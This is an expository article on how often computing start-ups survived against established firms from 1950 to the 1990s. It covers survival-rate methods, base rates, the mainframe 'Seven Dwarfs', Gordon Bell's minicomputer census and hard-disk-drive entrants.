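# How often start-ups survived against established firms in computing and the early internet, and what predicted it

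## What survival means and how it is measured

Between about 1950 and 2005, the computer industry moved from room-sized mainframes to minicomputers, personal computers and the early web. Economists can therefore study several contests between new and established firms within one lifetime. They use the term incumbents for firms that already led the market at each step, or sold the older product that the new one threatened. An entrant is any firm newly selling in a market. Some entrants are start-ups, which have no earlier business. Others are diversifying entrants, such as a typewriter maker that begins to sell computers and already has factories, salesmen and customers.

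Measuring how often start-ups survived against established firms requires a base rate, which is the share of a defined group of firms that met a given outcome within a given time. For example, a base rate could be that half the firms that began making a product between 1975 and 1980 had stopped by 1985. "Most start-ups fail" is too vague to be a base rate because it doesn't specify which start-ups, what failing means or by when. People usually describe contests between start-ups and incumbents in one of two ways. In the first, the incumbent notices the newcomer, copies its product and crushes it. In the second, which owes much to Clayton Christensen's theory of disruption, the incumbent listens to its best customers and ignores a cheap, inferior product until it is too late. There are real cases of both, but those cases don't show how often each outcome happened.

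### From a list of firms to a survival rate

In a hypothetical market, 60 start-ups enter in January 1990 and another 40 in January 1992, and a researcher stops collecting data at the end of 1992. Ten of the first group exit in their first year, ten in their second and four in their third. Ten of the second group exit in their first year. When the study ends, 66 of the 100 start-ups are still operating.

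Reporting a three-year survival rate of 66% would be wrong, because 30 of the 66 surviving firms have been in business for only one year. Leaving out those 30 gives 36 survivors among 70 firms, or 51%, which is too low because it still counts the failures among the firms that started later.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, avoids both mistakes by treating each year of a firm's age separately. For each year, the researcher counts the firms under observation at the start and calculates the share that exited during the year. This share is the hazard rate, the chance that a firm still operating at the start of the year exits during it. Multiplying together the yearly shares that did not exit gives the cumulative survival rate.

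| Year after entry | Firms observed | Exits | Hazard rate | Cumulative survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 50 | 10 | 20% | 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% |
| Third | 40 | 4 | 10% | 0.64 × 0.90 = 57.6% |

Only 50 firms remain under observation in the second year, because 20 have exited and 30 were still alive when the study closed. Statisticians call those 30 firms "censored". Each counts for the year the researcher could observe it, then leaves the calculation without being counted as a success or a failure.

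The method assumes that the censored firms would have exited at the same rate as the others. That looks doubtful here, because the late group lost 25% of its members in the first year and the early group lost 17%, so 57.6% is probably too high. The assumption may also fail in real markets. *Creating and Surviving in New Industries* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2004) compared entrants across a century of American product innovations. Firms that entered before the number of producers took off survived more often than those that entered between that point and the take-off in sales, and both groups outlasted later entrants. Within each group, the order of entry made no difference.

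### Choices that move the number

A researcher measuring survival must first decide which firms count as entrants. Dunne, Roberts and Samuelson (1988), in *Patterns of Firm Entry and Exit in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, sorted the entrants of 1963 to 1982 into new firms, existing firms that opened new plants, and existing firms that changed what their existing plants made. Long-run failure rates differed among the three groups, so a single average rate may describe none of them well.

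Official survival figures mostly count places of business rather than firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions* page explains that the American data follow establishments, so a chain's new branch counts as an opening even though the chain has only expanded. The Bureau has sometimes used a stricter definition, as in *New business establishments* (2005), which covered only new firms that opened a single establishment.

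Survival rates also depend on when counting starts. Utah Department of Workforce Services' *Establishment Turnover in Utah* (2025) notes that the Bureau's yearly figures include only businesses that survived to their first March, so a shop that opens in April and closes the following January never appears in them. Such early closures are common. Knaup, in *Characteristics of Survival*, found that 13% of the establishments that opened in the second quarter of 1998 had closed within six months, and about 60% were still open after two years.

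Survival rates depend on how long businesses are followed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) followed one group for 23 years, to March 2017. A writer can make new businesses look doomed by quoting that 18%, or sturdy by quoting a first-year survival rate, which is usually near 80%. Both figures are correct, but they cannot be compared because they cover different lengths of time.

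Acquisition causes the most trouble in computing, where incumbents bought a great many start-ups. Most lists drop a firm bought by a rival just as they drop a bankrupt one, although some founders sold at the height of their success and others sold little more than leftover assets. Suppose that five of the ten second-year exits in the invented market were acquisitions. Counting them as exits leaves three-year survival at 57.6%, while reclassifying them as censored on the last day of that year raises it to 64.8%. Censoring is also imperfect, because buyers do not pick their targets at random. Establishment data tend instead to overstate how long firms survive. When a company with several sites splits or combines them, the Bureau carries over the original birth date, so a factory can still count as surviving after its first owner has gone.

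A survival rate also depends on which firms are counted. Survivorship bias comes from studying only the firms that lasted or became famous enough to be remembered. Most people asked to list the early makers of personal computers would name Apple. Fewer would name MITS, which disappeared after a burst of sales, although Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* describes its Altair as the first personal computer on the market. A survival rate based on remembered firms will nearly always be too high, but it will be too low if the firms are remembered for collapsing spectacularly. Researchers can avoid this bias by starting with a list made at the time, such as a trade directory, and tracing every firm on it.

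### Survival, independence, profit and leadership

The case of the British company EMI shows that "failure" can mean many different things. EMI, best known for its records, brought the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973. Teece recounts that by 1978 EMI had lost the lead to Technicare, which General Electric soon overtook. In 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business drove the company into a takeover by Thorn Electrical Industries. General Electric later bought the scanner operation from Thorn.

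EMI led its market for about five years, then lost its independence, and had left the market by the eighth year. It continued to collect royalties from the invention. EMI's outcome would therefore differ between studies of market exit, independence and profit. Makers of compatible machines ended IBM's dominance in personal computers within a few years, but Teece judged that IBM's product had still earned an attractive return. Below, survival means that a firm was still operating in the market, unless a study used another definition.

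### How long new businesses last in general

Any figure for computing needs an ordinary one beside it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics followed American establishments that opened in the year to March 2013 for a decade:

| Share still operating after | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private establishments | 79.6% | 50.6% | 34.7% |
| Manufacturing | 82.6% | 57.7% | 43.6% |
| Information | 74.9% | 44.3% | 29.1% |

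The "information" sector includes software publishing, telecommunications and much of the web. Its ten-year survival rate was the second lowest of any sector, above only mining and oil. Computer and chip makers are classed under manufacturing, where the rate was among the highest. Software and hardware start-ups therefore have different survival benchmarks, even before any comparison with established firms.

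The yearly hazard rates behind the first row fall quickly with age, from 20.4% in the first year to 13.4% in the second and 8.5% in the fifth, and then stay between about 6% and 8%. A forecast that uses a new firm's rates for a five-year-old firm will therefore underestimate its chance of survival.

Newer figures are close to these. Axios (2025) reports that 51.6% of US businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still open five years later, with state rates ranging from 41.1% in Washington to 57.6% in West Virginia. WFTV's *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (2026), which uses data up to March 2026, reports that 34,036 of 75,380 Florida establishments (45.2%) had lasted five years, compared with 49.4% of the group a year older. Even first-year survival can vary widely with time and place. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that it ranged from 71.4%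 for establishments born in the South Atlantic states in 2008 to 84.6% for those born in the Pacific states in 2021. On this evidence, a five-year survival rate of 45% or 55% among entrants to a computing industry would be unremarkable.

This series starts only in the 1990s, and the evidence for the mainframe era is thinner. Hopenhayn (1992) cited studies in which more than 40% of manufacturing firms disappeared over a five-year period and were replaced by new ones. That figure covers firms of every age. In *The Growth and Failure of U. S. Manufacturing Plants*, Dunne, Roberts and Samuelson (1989) found that failure rates fell with both age and size among more than 200,000 plants that entered between 1967 and 1977. If the same pattern holds for firms, new ones must have failed more often than the average.

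### Experience before entry

The standard evidence that a firm's past affects its chances comes from television manufacturing. In *Dominance by Birthright*, Steven Klepper and Kenneth Simons (2000) traced the American makers of television sets, many of which had made radios first. The radio makers survived longer than the newcomers, won larger market shares and did more of the innovating. The established radio firms came to dominate a new technology that could have displaced them.

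Why they did so is harder to establish. Radio makers had dealers, brand names and engineers in a neighbouring field. Or they may simply have been better run, since the bad companies had already gone out of business in radio. But the effect extends beyond television. In *Entrant Experience and Plant Exit*, Dunne, Klimek and Roberts examined seven regional manufacturing industries in the United States and found that a producer's experience on entry affected both its chance of exit and how it left, after controlling for other features of the plant and market.

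### Copying and complementary assets

A dealer network is an example of what the economist David Teece called complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides the invention to profit from it, such as factories, distribution, service or a library of content. In *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (1986), Teece used the idea to explain why inventors so often lose to imitators. His argument depends on two conditions.

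One condition is how easily others can copy the product. Patents, copyrights, trade secrets or the difficulty of the technology may prevent copying. Teece thought strong protection was the exception, because competitors can "invent around" many patents at modest cost. The other condition is who holds the complementary assets. Some are generic, like a factory that can make any running shoe. Others are specialized to the product, which makes them slow to build and risky to rent.

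If an invention is hard to copy, the inventor has time to correct a bad first design, then build the assets it lacks or hire them on decent terms. Otherwise, rivals soon sell much the same thing, and customers buy from whichever company can make it cheaply, get it into shops and repair it. EMI's scanner needed more training and servicing than hospitals were used to, and EMI could not supply them, while General Electric and Technicare could.

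Early in a market, firms compete over what the product should be, and volumes are too small to justify building specialized factories. Once buyers settle on a dominant design, as they did with IBM's System/360 mainframe, firms compete more on price and scale, and complementary assets such as these factories start to determine the outcome.

Teece wrote about who collects the profit, which is not the same as who survives, but some predictions for entrants follow:

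- Start-ups should do best where they can protect the invention, or where they arrive before a dominant design and can rent everything else they need.
- Where copying is easy and the other assets are generic, many start-ups should get in, few should earn much, and a shakeout is likely.
- Where copying is easy and incumbents hold specialized assets, start-ups should mostly sell out, find a partner or exit. Diversifying entrants that bring the right assets with them should beat start-ups.
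- Intellectual property should make the most difference to survival in that last setting, because a start-up there has little else to bargain with.

Teece illustrated his framework with cases whose outcomes were already known, so they cannot show how often its predictions hold. Analysts may also reason in a circle, deciding that protection was weak because imitators won. Courts later upheld some of EMI's patent claims, but by then competitors had taken its scanner apart and copied the main features. A fair test would classify the market before looking at who survived.

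### Capital intensity and capital raised

Capital intensity is how much plant, equipment or other investment a business needs for each unit of output. It differs from capital raised, which is how much a particular firm has obtained from investors. A chip maker with its own factory has a capital-intensive business even if it has raised little, while an online shop can raise a large sum and spend most of it on advertising. The fact that specialized assets cost money therefore does not show that start-ups with more money are more likely to survive.

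High capital intensity keeps many would-be entrants out, so those that do enter are likely to be larger and better prepared, which may partly explain why manufacturers outlast information businesses in the Bureau's figures. It also leaves a firm with heavy fixed costs if sales fall short. Raising capital gives a firm time to find customers, but investors try to back firms they expect to last, so a finding that well-funded start-ups survived more often would not prove that the funding saved them.

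A firm can sometimes avoid the capital investment its industry requires by using another company's equipment. To get a laser printer, Apple persuaded Canon to supply subsystems from Canon's copiers. Teece notes that Canon agreed only after Apple had contracted to pay for a set number of them. Apple avoided the cost of developing the subsystems but took on much of the financial risk.

### When a forecast of failure can be scored

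Teece also made a forecast, almost in passing. By the end of 1984 IBM had shipped more than 500,000 personal computers and, he wrote, "may have irreversibly eclipsed Apple in the PC industry." IBM sold its personal-computer business in 2005 and Apple still sells Macs, but the forecast was too vague to be called wrong. "May" allows for either result, "eclipsed" could refer to sales, profit or influence, and Teece gave no date.

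A forecast can be scored only if it includes a named firm or group of firms, an outcome that an outsider could check, and a date. "Apple will have stopped selling computers by 1995" meets these conditions and was false. "The small computer makers are finished" can't be scored because it doesn't specify which makers, what counts as finished, or a date.

Even a forecast that comes true may show no skill. Someone who predicted in 2013 that most of that year's new businesses would be gone within ten years was right, but anyone who knew the base rate could have said the same. It is therefore useful to compare a forecaster with someone who knows only that rate. Where forecasters give probabilities, the Brier score allows an exact comparison. It is the squared gap between the stated probability of failure and the result (1 if the firm failed, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the firms, so a lower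 score is better. If 50 of 100 entrants fail, a forecaster who gave each a 90% chance of failing scores 0.41, while one who gave each a 50% chance scores 0.25. Predictions about computing firms seldom came with a probability, so most can only be checked more crudely, by whether the named firms had met the stated outcome by the date given.

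## Mainframes and minicomputers, 1950 to 1985

Mainframes are a reasonable test of whether money could get an entrant past a strong incumbent. IBM led the market from the 1950s on, and General Electric's *Computer Department Executive Presentation* (1964) put IBM's share at about 74%. Most of the rest went to seven American companies that the trade nicknamed the Seven Dwarfs: Burroughs, Control Data, General Electric, Honeywell, NCR, RCA and Univac, the computer division of Sperry Rand. Only Control Data had begun as a computer start-up. The other six computer businesses belonged to companies that already sold other products, such as light bulbs or cash registers. General Electric and RCA, which were among the largest companies in the country, were the first to leave the market.

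### Why leasing used so much capital

Most customers rented their mainframes. RCA's monthly rent was one-fiftieth of the sale price, according to *Historical Narrative* (1980), an account of the industry that argued IBM's side in the US government's 1969 antitrust suit. A $1 million machine therefore rented for $20,000 a month and took more than four years to earn its sale price in rent. General Electric's executives thought a family of computers lasted only four to six years before a competitor's made it obsolete.

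Suppose a company builds one such machine a month for $400,000 and leases it out at once. Its monthly rental income doesn't cover its monthly building costs until the twentieth month, when it is $3.8 million short in total, and it doesn't recover that shortfall until the thirty-ninth month. If it builds two machines a month, the shortfall doubles. These figures exclude the costs of design, sales and repairs.

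A mainframe maker that won customers quickly could therefore report worse financial results than one that wasn't growing. George Snively, a General Electric veteran, complained in *Letters from George Snively to Barney Oldfield* that hardly anyone at the company understood this. When General Electric planned a new line in 1969, its computer managers asked for $858 million over six years, about half of it to finance the machines they expected to lease.

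RCA made its results look better by booking 70% of the revenue from some five-year leases in the first year, which worked only as long as customers kept the machines.

### General Electric, RCA and Xerox leave

General Electric had the money to compete with IBM but for years did not want to. In 1950 one of its managers, George Metcalf, tried to interest two insurance companies in a computer. According to *The Rise and Fall of the General Electric Corporation Computer Department* (Lee, 1995), IBM's president, Thomas Watson Sr., called Metcalf in and threatened to stop buying General Electric's motors and vacuum tubes. These orders were a very small part of General Electric's income, but its president, Ralph Cordiner, told Metcalf to stop. This is the clearest case in the history of mainframes of an established firm trying to scare off a new competitor, though it rests on Metcalf's recollection,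 published four decades later.

The company got into computers anyway, because a division head signed a 1956 contract with the Bank of America without Cordiner's review. By the late 1960s it had bought into computer makers in France and Italy and was supporting seven product lines that could not run each other's programs. A former manager testified that the computer business got a new head about every eighteen months, usually someone who knew nothing about computers.

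In late 1969 General Electric's chairman asked three executives to review computers, jet engines and nuclear power, the company's three most expensive new ventures. None of the executives had run a computer business, and they worked on the review part-time. General Electric had contracts with customers for engines and reactors, so computers were the easiest venture to give up. In their report, the executives called the $858 million computer plan "a hazardous project", and General Electric merged most of its computer business into Honeywell's in 1970.

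General Electric's auditors put the loss on its domestic business computers at about $163 million from 1957 to September 1970, including a share of head-office costs. The *Historical Narrative* disputes that the company lost money overall, because it received Honeywell shares in return. The shares were worth about $337 million at the prices of the years in which they arrived. But comparing the two figures makes General Electric's result look better than it was, because the shares also paid for its European subsidiaries, whose costs are not in the $163 million, and some of the shares arrived as late as 1977, after years of inflation.

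RCA's exit was more sudden. *US vs IBM Exhibit 14971* (1980) quotes testimony from RCA's former chief computer engineer acknowledging that the company had the money and skill to sell commercial computers in the early 1950s. It delivered none until 1956. In 1964 it announced the Spectra 70, which it designed to run programs written for IBM's System/360. In 1970 it brought out a cheaper line with much the same technology, hoping to attract IBM customers who were ready for a bigger machine. The consultant Frederic Withington warned that RCA's own customers would switch instead, and they did, returning their rented Spectras and ordering the new machines. RCA had to pay for new computers while the old ones sat unrented in growing numbers. A company task force blamed about 70% of the returns on RCA's new line and only 18% on competitors.

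Manufacturing costs were about 42% of RCA's computer revenue in early 1971, according to an executive who recalled figures of about 24% for Sperry Rand, 21% for Burroughs and 15% or less for IBM. Size can't explain the whole difference, because Burroughs was not very large.

In July 1971 RCA's president told his computer staff that rumours of a sale were unfounded. On 16 September he and three other executives, none of whom had worked in the computer division, met for an hour and a half and decided to recommend leaving the computer business. The board agreed the next day. It had a forecast of $137 million to $187 million in further losses by 1976 and a need for $702 million in investment. Some in the division thought the investment figure was far too high. Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular* (2026) puts RCA's market share at the time below 10%.

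RCA's computer business had an operating loss of about $241 million before tax from 1958 to 1971. Writers often misstate this loss. Computer History Museum's *What Happened on September 17th* gives it as $490 million, but that was the reserve RCA set aside for the cost of leaving the business, which it later cut to $412 million. The price Sperry Rand paid for the business is uncertain. The *Historical Narrative* gives about $137 million, while *UNIVAC Series 70*, a guide for computer buyers, gives $70 million plus royalties, and the royalties may explain the difference. Sperry did well from the purchase. By the end of 1974, the RCA machines had brought in about $370 million in sales, rent and maintenance, and 77% of the customers were still using them.

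Xerox also tried to make mainframes, by buying a successful start-up. In 1969 it paid more than $950 million in stock for Scientific Data Systems, according to Time's *Business*, and in 1975 it gave up. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on July 21st* puts Xerox's losses over five years of making mainframes at $264 million.

These cases are poor evidence that capital was useless. General Electric's later chairman, Reginald Jones, testified that the company never gave computers the people and money they warranted. After leaving the computer business, it borrowed about $625 million in four years and spent it on other things. Having a rich parent did not ensure that a computer division got enough money, because the division would lose money for years and had to compete with the parent's other uses for it.

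How far IBM drove these companies out is less clear. Jones and RCA's president both testified that nothing IBM did had forced their companies to leave, which suited IBM's defence. Yet RCA's board paper gave IBM's size as a reason why growth and profit would be "extremely difficult", and General Electric's reviewers did not want to bet half a billion dollars against "one of the world's strongest corporations". IBM's strength could therefore have influenced RCA's decision in 1971 even if IBM had taken no particular action against it.

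The other five Dwarfs stayed in the mainframe market with small shares. By the mid-1970s IBM was the only consistently profitable mainframe maker, and History of Computer Communications' *The Minicomputer* says the other five offered "token competition". Control Data's president, William Norris, thought only companies with no other business could succeed in computers, and Lee judged that the record supported this view. Honeywell was an exception, since it also made thermostats and stayed in computers until the 1980s.

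Five of the seven Dwarfs (71%) were still making mainframes in 1984, fourteen years after 1970. That rate is a poor guide to how often entrants in general survived, because a company had to be established already to earn the nickname.

### Patents and compatible machines

Patents protected IBM less than its size might suggest. In January 1956 it settled a government antitrust suit by accepting a consent decree that required it to license its computing patents to anyone who applied, at reasonable royalties. AT&T had accepted a decree opening its own patents the day before. IBM also had to offer its machines for sale, where before it had only leased them. That let independent leasing companies buy IBM computers and rent them out for less than IBM charged. By 1971 their discounts were taking business from RCA as well as IBM.

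IBM's patents on core memory, the standard way of storing data inside a computer, did not keep competitors out. Lee writes that IBM "cornered the market" in core memory by buying the rights to two inventors' patents, but RCA and the early minicomputer makers all sold machines that used it.

Sperry Rand held a patent that looked much stronger, on ENIAC, the electronic computer that John Mauchly and Presper Eckert built for the US Army in the 1940s. They had founded one of the first computer start-ups, run short of money and sold it to Remington Rand in 1950. Remington Rand became part of Sperry Rand, which obtained the patent in 1964 and demanded royalties from Honeywell and other computer makers. In October 1973 a federal judge ruled the patent invalid. He found that the inventors had applied too long after first using the machine, and that they had taken basic ideas from an earlier computer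 by the physicist John Atanasoff. The ruling came too late to matter to General Electric or RCA, but it meant that later entrants owed no royalties on the basic idea of an electronic computer.

Because IBM's designs had so little legal protection, competitors could sell to IBM's own customers. In December 1963 Honeywell announced the Honeywell 200 and a program called Liberator that converted software from the IBM 1401, then IBM's best-selling computer. One IBM manager called it the most severe threat in the company's history. IBM responded within four months with a small System/360 that was two or three times as powerful as the 1401 for less than one and a half times the price. By December 1964 an IBM executive still counted about 300 customers lost to the 200. Honeywell built a family of machines around the 200 and prospered for the rest of the decade.

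Other companies copied only part of the system. Telex, Memorex, Ampex and others sold tape drives, disk drives or memory that customers could plug into an IBM computer. Trade secret law gave IBM some protection. In 1973 a court awarded Telex more than $350 million in antitrust damages, but it also ordered Telex to pay IBM nearly $22 million for taking its secrets and copying its manuals. An appeals court threw out Telex's award in 1975 and upheld most of IBM's.

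Gene Amdahl, who had been a chief designer of the System/360, went furthest. He left IBM in 1970 to found a start-up that would make a faster version. Amdahl Corporation shipped its first computer in 1975, and the Japanese company Fujitsu provided much of its money and manufacturing. That fits Teece's argument that where copying is easy, a start-up needs a partner with factories, though it is only one case. Compatible machines may have hurt IBM's old rivals most. By 1984 the rivals' market share was falling as customers settled on IBM-compatible hardware as a standard, and Honeywell and Univac had begun distributing Japanese mainframes.

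### A cheaper way in

Minicomputer makers needed far less capital than mainframe makers. Minicomputers were small general-purpose machines that a laboratory or factory could buy for itself. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which established the market, was founded in 1957 by Kenneth Olsen and Harlan Anderson, engineers from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The venture capital firm American Research & Development provided the $70,000 they started with and took 70% of the company.

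Georges Doriot, who ran the venture firm, had told the pair to keep the word "computer" out of their pitch. General Electric and RCA were losing money on computers, and he said his board would never believe that two young engineers could do better. They offered to make circuit modules instead and brought out a computer two years later. It used important circuits from a machine Olsen had helped design with government money at Lincoln Laboratory. MIT could have objected, but one of Olsen's old bosses advised it to do nothing.

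DEC's PDP-8 of 1965 cost $18,000, when a mainframe rented for about $20,000 a month. DEC sold many of its computers to original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), which built them into their own products, such as medical scanners or machine tools. The OEMs wrote the specialized software and supported the final users, so DEC could grow without a sales force like IBM's or a large stock of leased machines. DEC sold about 50,000 PDP-8s.

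Mainframe makers paid little attention to minicomputers because they almost never competed with them for a sale. IBM introduced its first conventional minicomputer, the Series/1, only in 1976, after banks and insurers had begun buying from other companies. The delay looks like an incumbent ignoring a cheap product, but the antitrust suit may also have made IBM cautious.

### Bell's census

Success on this scale attracted many competitors. The engineer Gordon Bell (1984), who had designed several of DEC's computers and later ran its engineering, listed the American companies that tried to make minicomputers and recorded what happened to them. His list is the nearest thing to a base rate for the period. It includes dozens of companies that hardly anyone remembers, such as Atron, Datamate and Omnus, so it avoids the worst of survivorship bias.

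The counts below come from an online copy of his table, *91 US minicomputer company attempts from 1968 to 1982*. "Strong success" means a company grew quickly or became a leading supplier. "Any survival" also includes companies that were still making minicomputers but had declined or kept to a niche. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| Origin | Ventures | Strong success | Declined or niche | Stopped | Strong success rate | Any survival |
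|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent start-ups | 49 | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4% | 20% |
| Start-ups that merged | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 20% | 40% |
| *All start-ups* | *59* | *4* | *10* | *45* | *7%* | *24%* |
| Existing computer firms | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 25% | 50% |
| Firms from other industries | 25 | 1 | 3 | 21 | 4% | 16% |
| *All ventures* | *92* | *7* | *15* | *70* | *8%* | *24%* |

Start-ups did at least as well as companies that came in from other industries. Of those 25 companies, 21 gave up. The 25 included Motorola, Litton, Lockheed, Westinghouse and RCA, which were all much better funded than a typical start-up. The difference in survival is small, since two more survivors would have raised these companies' rate from 16% to 24%, the same as the start-ups' rate.

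The outsiders' only strong success, Hewlett-Packard, is also debatable. It got into minicomputers by buying a small start-up called Dymec, and Bell admitted that one might call this a merger. Counting it as a start-up would leave the other outsiders with no strong successes in 24 attempts.

Experience in computers seems to have helped more than size or money. Half of the existing computer firms survived, but there were only eight. The two strong successes among them were DEC, which already led the market, and IBM. Together, those eight and the firms that diversified from other industries had a survival rate of 24%, the same as the start-ups. In television manufacturing, by contrast, the established radio makers clearly outlasted the newcomers.

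Start-ups that merged did twice as well as those that stayed independent. Bell concluded that merging improved a start-up's chances. It may have, but buyers also choose the start-ups that look strongest, and ten mergers are too few to separate the two effects. The table also counts as failures some mergers that were excellent for the sellers. Scientific Data Systems is among the six merged start-ups that stopped making minicomputers, although its owners had received more than $950 million in Xerox stock.

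The totals vary slightly between versions. The text of Bell's article gives about 100 ventures and 23 survivors, while the table gives 92 and 22. The text also gives 50 independent start-ups rather than 49, and 23 outside firms rather than 25. The online copy has 91 in its title, though its groups add up to 92. In a later summary in *A Personal CyberMuseum*, Bell gave "almost 100 companies" for 1965 to 1985. These differences change the main rates by no more than about two percentage points. *History of Computer Communications* has a more serious mistake. It gives a failure rate of 53% because its version of the table leaves the 25 outside firms unsorted, and counting them properly raises the rate to 76%.

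Minicomputer makers probably fared worse than new manufacturers usually do, but Bell's table doesn't show by how much. His 24% isn't directly comparable with the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, in which 43.6% of recent manufacturing establishments lasted ten years. Bell was looking back 12 to 16 years on the ventures of 1968 to 1972, and he counted a company as stopped if it gave up minicomputers, even if it prospered elsewhere, as Motorola did. He gave no exit dates, so nobody can calculate yearly hazard rates from his table. The ventures also began at different times, with DEC starting a decade before the rush and IBM joining after it.

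### How Data General and Prime got in

Only two of the 49 independent start-ups became strong successes, and both offered something that DEC did not yet sell. Former DEC employees founded one of them, Data General. In 1967 the DEC engineer Edson de Castro proposed a family of compatible 16-bit computers, which would handle data in larger pieces than the 12-bit PDP-8. Senior managers thought the plan was too risky, and the heads of DEC's product lines thought it would reduce their own roles. De Castro and two colleagues resigned in April 1968 and announced their computer, the Nova, the following year.

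Data General's Nova was a simple machine that used newer integrated circuits than its competitors did, and it was priced below all of them. Bell thought Data General's late start was an advantage, because its engineers could use better parts and learn from other people's mistakes. Selling to OEMs also helped, because they spend a year or two designing a computer into their own product before they order many, which gives a young company time to build a factory and a service department.

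Prime entered the market with a technical advantage, a large virtual memory, which lets a program use more memory than the machine physically has. Its founder, Bill Poduska, had built a prototype computer with this feature at a NASA laboratory, and Prime brought out a minicomputer with it in 1973. The minicomputer could run demanding programs, such as those for computer-aided design, that had needed a bigger machine.

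DEC was slow to respond to both Data General and Prime. Its engineers struggled for two years to design a 16-bit computer before they took their plans to Bell, then teaching at Carnegie Mellon University. Bell didn't like them, so the group spent a long weekend on a new design from one of his students. DEC announced it as the PDP-11 in January 1970, before it had built one. Bell later remembered it as "just good enough to beat Data General's Nova". DEC sold more than 250,000 PDP-11s. The VAX, its answer to Prime, did not arrive until October 1977, but it also sold very well because DEC's factories and sales force were much larger than Prime's.

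DEC copied the newcomers' best ideas and used its complementary assets to sell them, and by Bell's account it regained the ground it had lost each time. Yet Data General and Prime were both still growing in 1984, fourteen years after DEC introduced the PDP-11. They survived because the market was growing fast enough for all three companies. Minicomputer revenue in the United States and abroad rose from $835 million in 1973 to $1.8 billion by 1976.

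### Why most of the others failed

Nearly all the failed ventures had built a working computer, but Bell thought they lacked an organization that could last. Some had weak engineering or marketing, some could not manufacture reliably, and some had too few products to keep customers who needed a bigger or different machine.

Bell was most critical of specialized hardware. He said that companies that designed a computer for one purpose, such as testing circuits or switching messages, "always failed to make successful minis", and that many fell behind in their main product as well. A specialized design limited the number of possible buyers, while a company with a cheap general-purpose machine could sell it for many purposes by adding special software. The machine-tool maker Cincinnati Milling built a minicomputer for its own products and later gave it up, and Bell thought it should have bought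 one instead.

Bell's list supports this only in part. He did not sort the ventures by type of hardware, so the list can't be used to compare the failure rates of specialists and generalists. Fifteen of his 22 survivors were in decline or in niches, which suggests that a narrow market could at least keep a company alive. Comten, which made communications processors, survived in a niche under NCR. Bell had also spent much of his career designing general-purpose computers for DEC, so he had reason to think well of them.

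Private investment surged in 1967 and 1968 and helped set off the rush of start-ups. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 then raised the tax on capital gains, and funding became scarce within a few years. Bell found no significant minicomputer company that started after 1972, though he left out Tandem, which began in 1974 and made computers designed to keep running when a part failed. Some of the 39 independent start-ups that stopped may have done so because they could not raise more money, even though they still had customers. Without a record of how much each start-up raised, nobody can tell whether the better-funded ones lasted longer.

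### The winners after 1984

Bell published his census near the minicomputer's peak. He warned in the same article that the makers of minicomputers would have trouble answering the microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip, because of their existing customers, their private standards and their large organizations. He gave no date, so the forecast can't be scored strictly, but it described what happened. (His forecast that IBM would go on winning fared worse in personal computers.)

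Prime's owners sold it to an investment firm in 1989, and it stopped designing computers in 1992. Compaq, a maker of personal computers, bought DEC in 1998, and the storage company EMC bought Data General in 1999. The two merged start-ups also changed hands again. Perkin-Elmer spun off the former Interdata in 1985, and Encore, the start-up where Bell worked when he wrote his article, acquired the former SEL in 1989. Of his seven strong successes, only IBM and Hewlett-Packard were still independent computer makers in 2000.

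| Strong successes in 1984 | Origin | Position at the start of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Data General | Independent start-up | Part of EMC |
| Prime | Independent start-up | No longer making computers |
| Interdata | Merged start-up | Spun off by its buyer |
| SEL | Merged start-up | Sold on by its buyer |
| DEC | Existing computer firm | Part of Compaq |
| IBM | Existing computer firm | Independent |
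| Hewlett-Packard | Firm from another industry | Independent |

On this longer view, the strong-success rate for independent start-ups falls from 4% to zero. But calling them all failures would be odd. Data General had been independent for 31 years and DEC for 41, and Compaq paid about $9.6 billion for DEC, which had started with $70,000. Most of the minicomputer makers around Boston were also sold rather than closed, according to Xconomy's *The Ongoing Story of the Route 128 Minicomputer Industry*. Hewlett-Packard, which later bought Compaq, was still taking orders in 2007 for a line of computers that DEC had launched in 1992.

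The number of IBM's mainframe rivals fell over the same years. Burroughs took over Sperry in 1986 to form Unisys. Honeywell had bought General Electric's computer business in 1970, but in September 1986 it began talks to hand control of its own computer business to NEC of Japan and Groupe Bull of France. Emory University's *This Day in Business History* quotes a company official as saying, "We just want out." IBM still had more than half the market.

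## Hard disk drives, 1956 to 1998

Mainframes and minicomputers came to rely on hard disk drives, which store data on spinning magnetic disks. IBM introduced the first one in 1956, and twenty years later the makers were all large, diversified corporations. By 1989, about 60% of the remaining producers were companies that had entered as start-ups since 1976. Clayton Christensen wrote his doctoral thesis at Harvard Business School about this change and built his theory of disruption on it. Disk drives have been the standard example of entrants beating incumbents ever since, although most of the entrants also failed.

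### How many entrants lasted

The counts come from *Disk/Trend Report*, a trade publication that recorded companies worldwide that announced a hard disk drive. *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries* (Christensen, Suarez and Utterback, 1996) used it to follow the industry to 1990. Interviews with more than 90 executives and a search of the trade press turned up only one company that the publication had missed, so survivorship bias is not a serious worry. Christensen gave a slightly later count in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997).

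| Period | Firms present in 1976 | Of these, still in the market | Later entrants | Failed | Entrants remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 to 1990 | 17 | 0 | 124 | 100 | 24 (19%) |
| 1976 to 1995 | 17 | 1 (IBM) | 129 | 109 | 20 (16%) |

The earlier count must leave out IBM's own drive business, which lasted until the early 2000s.

The entrants' 19% is a little worse than the 24% in Bell's minicomputer census, but *Disk/Trend Report* included companies that announced a drive and never made one. The 19% also includes diversifying entrants, because the counts do not separate them from start-ups.

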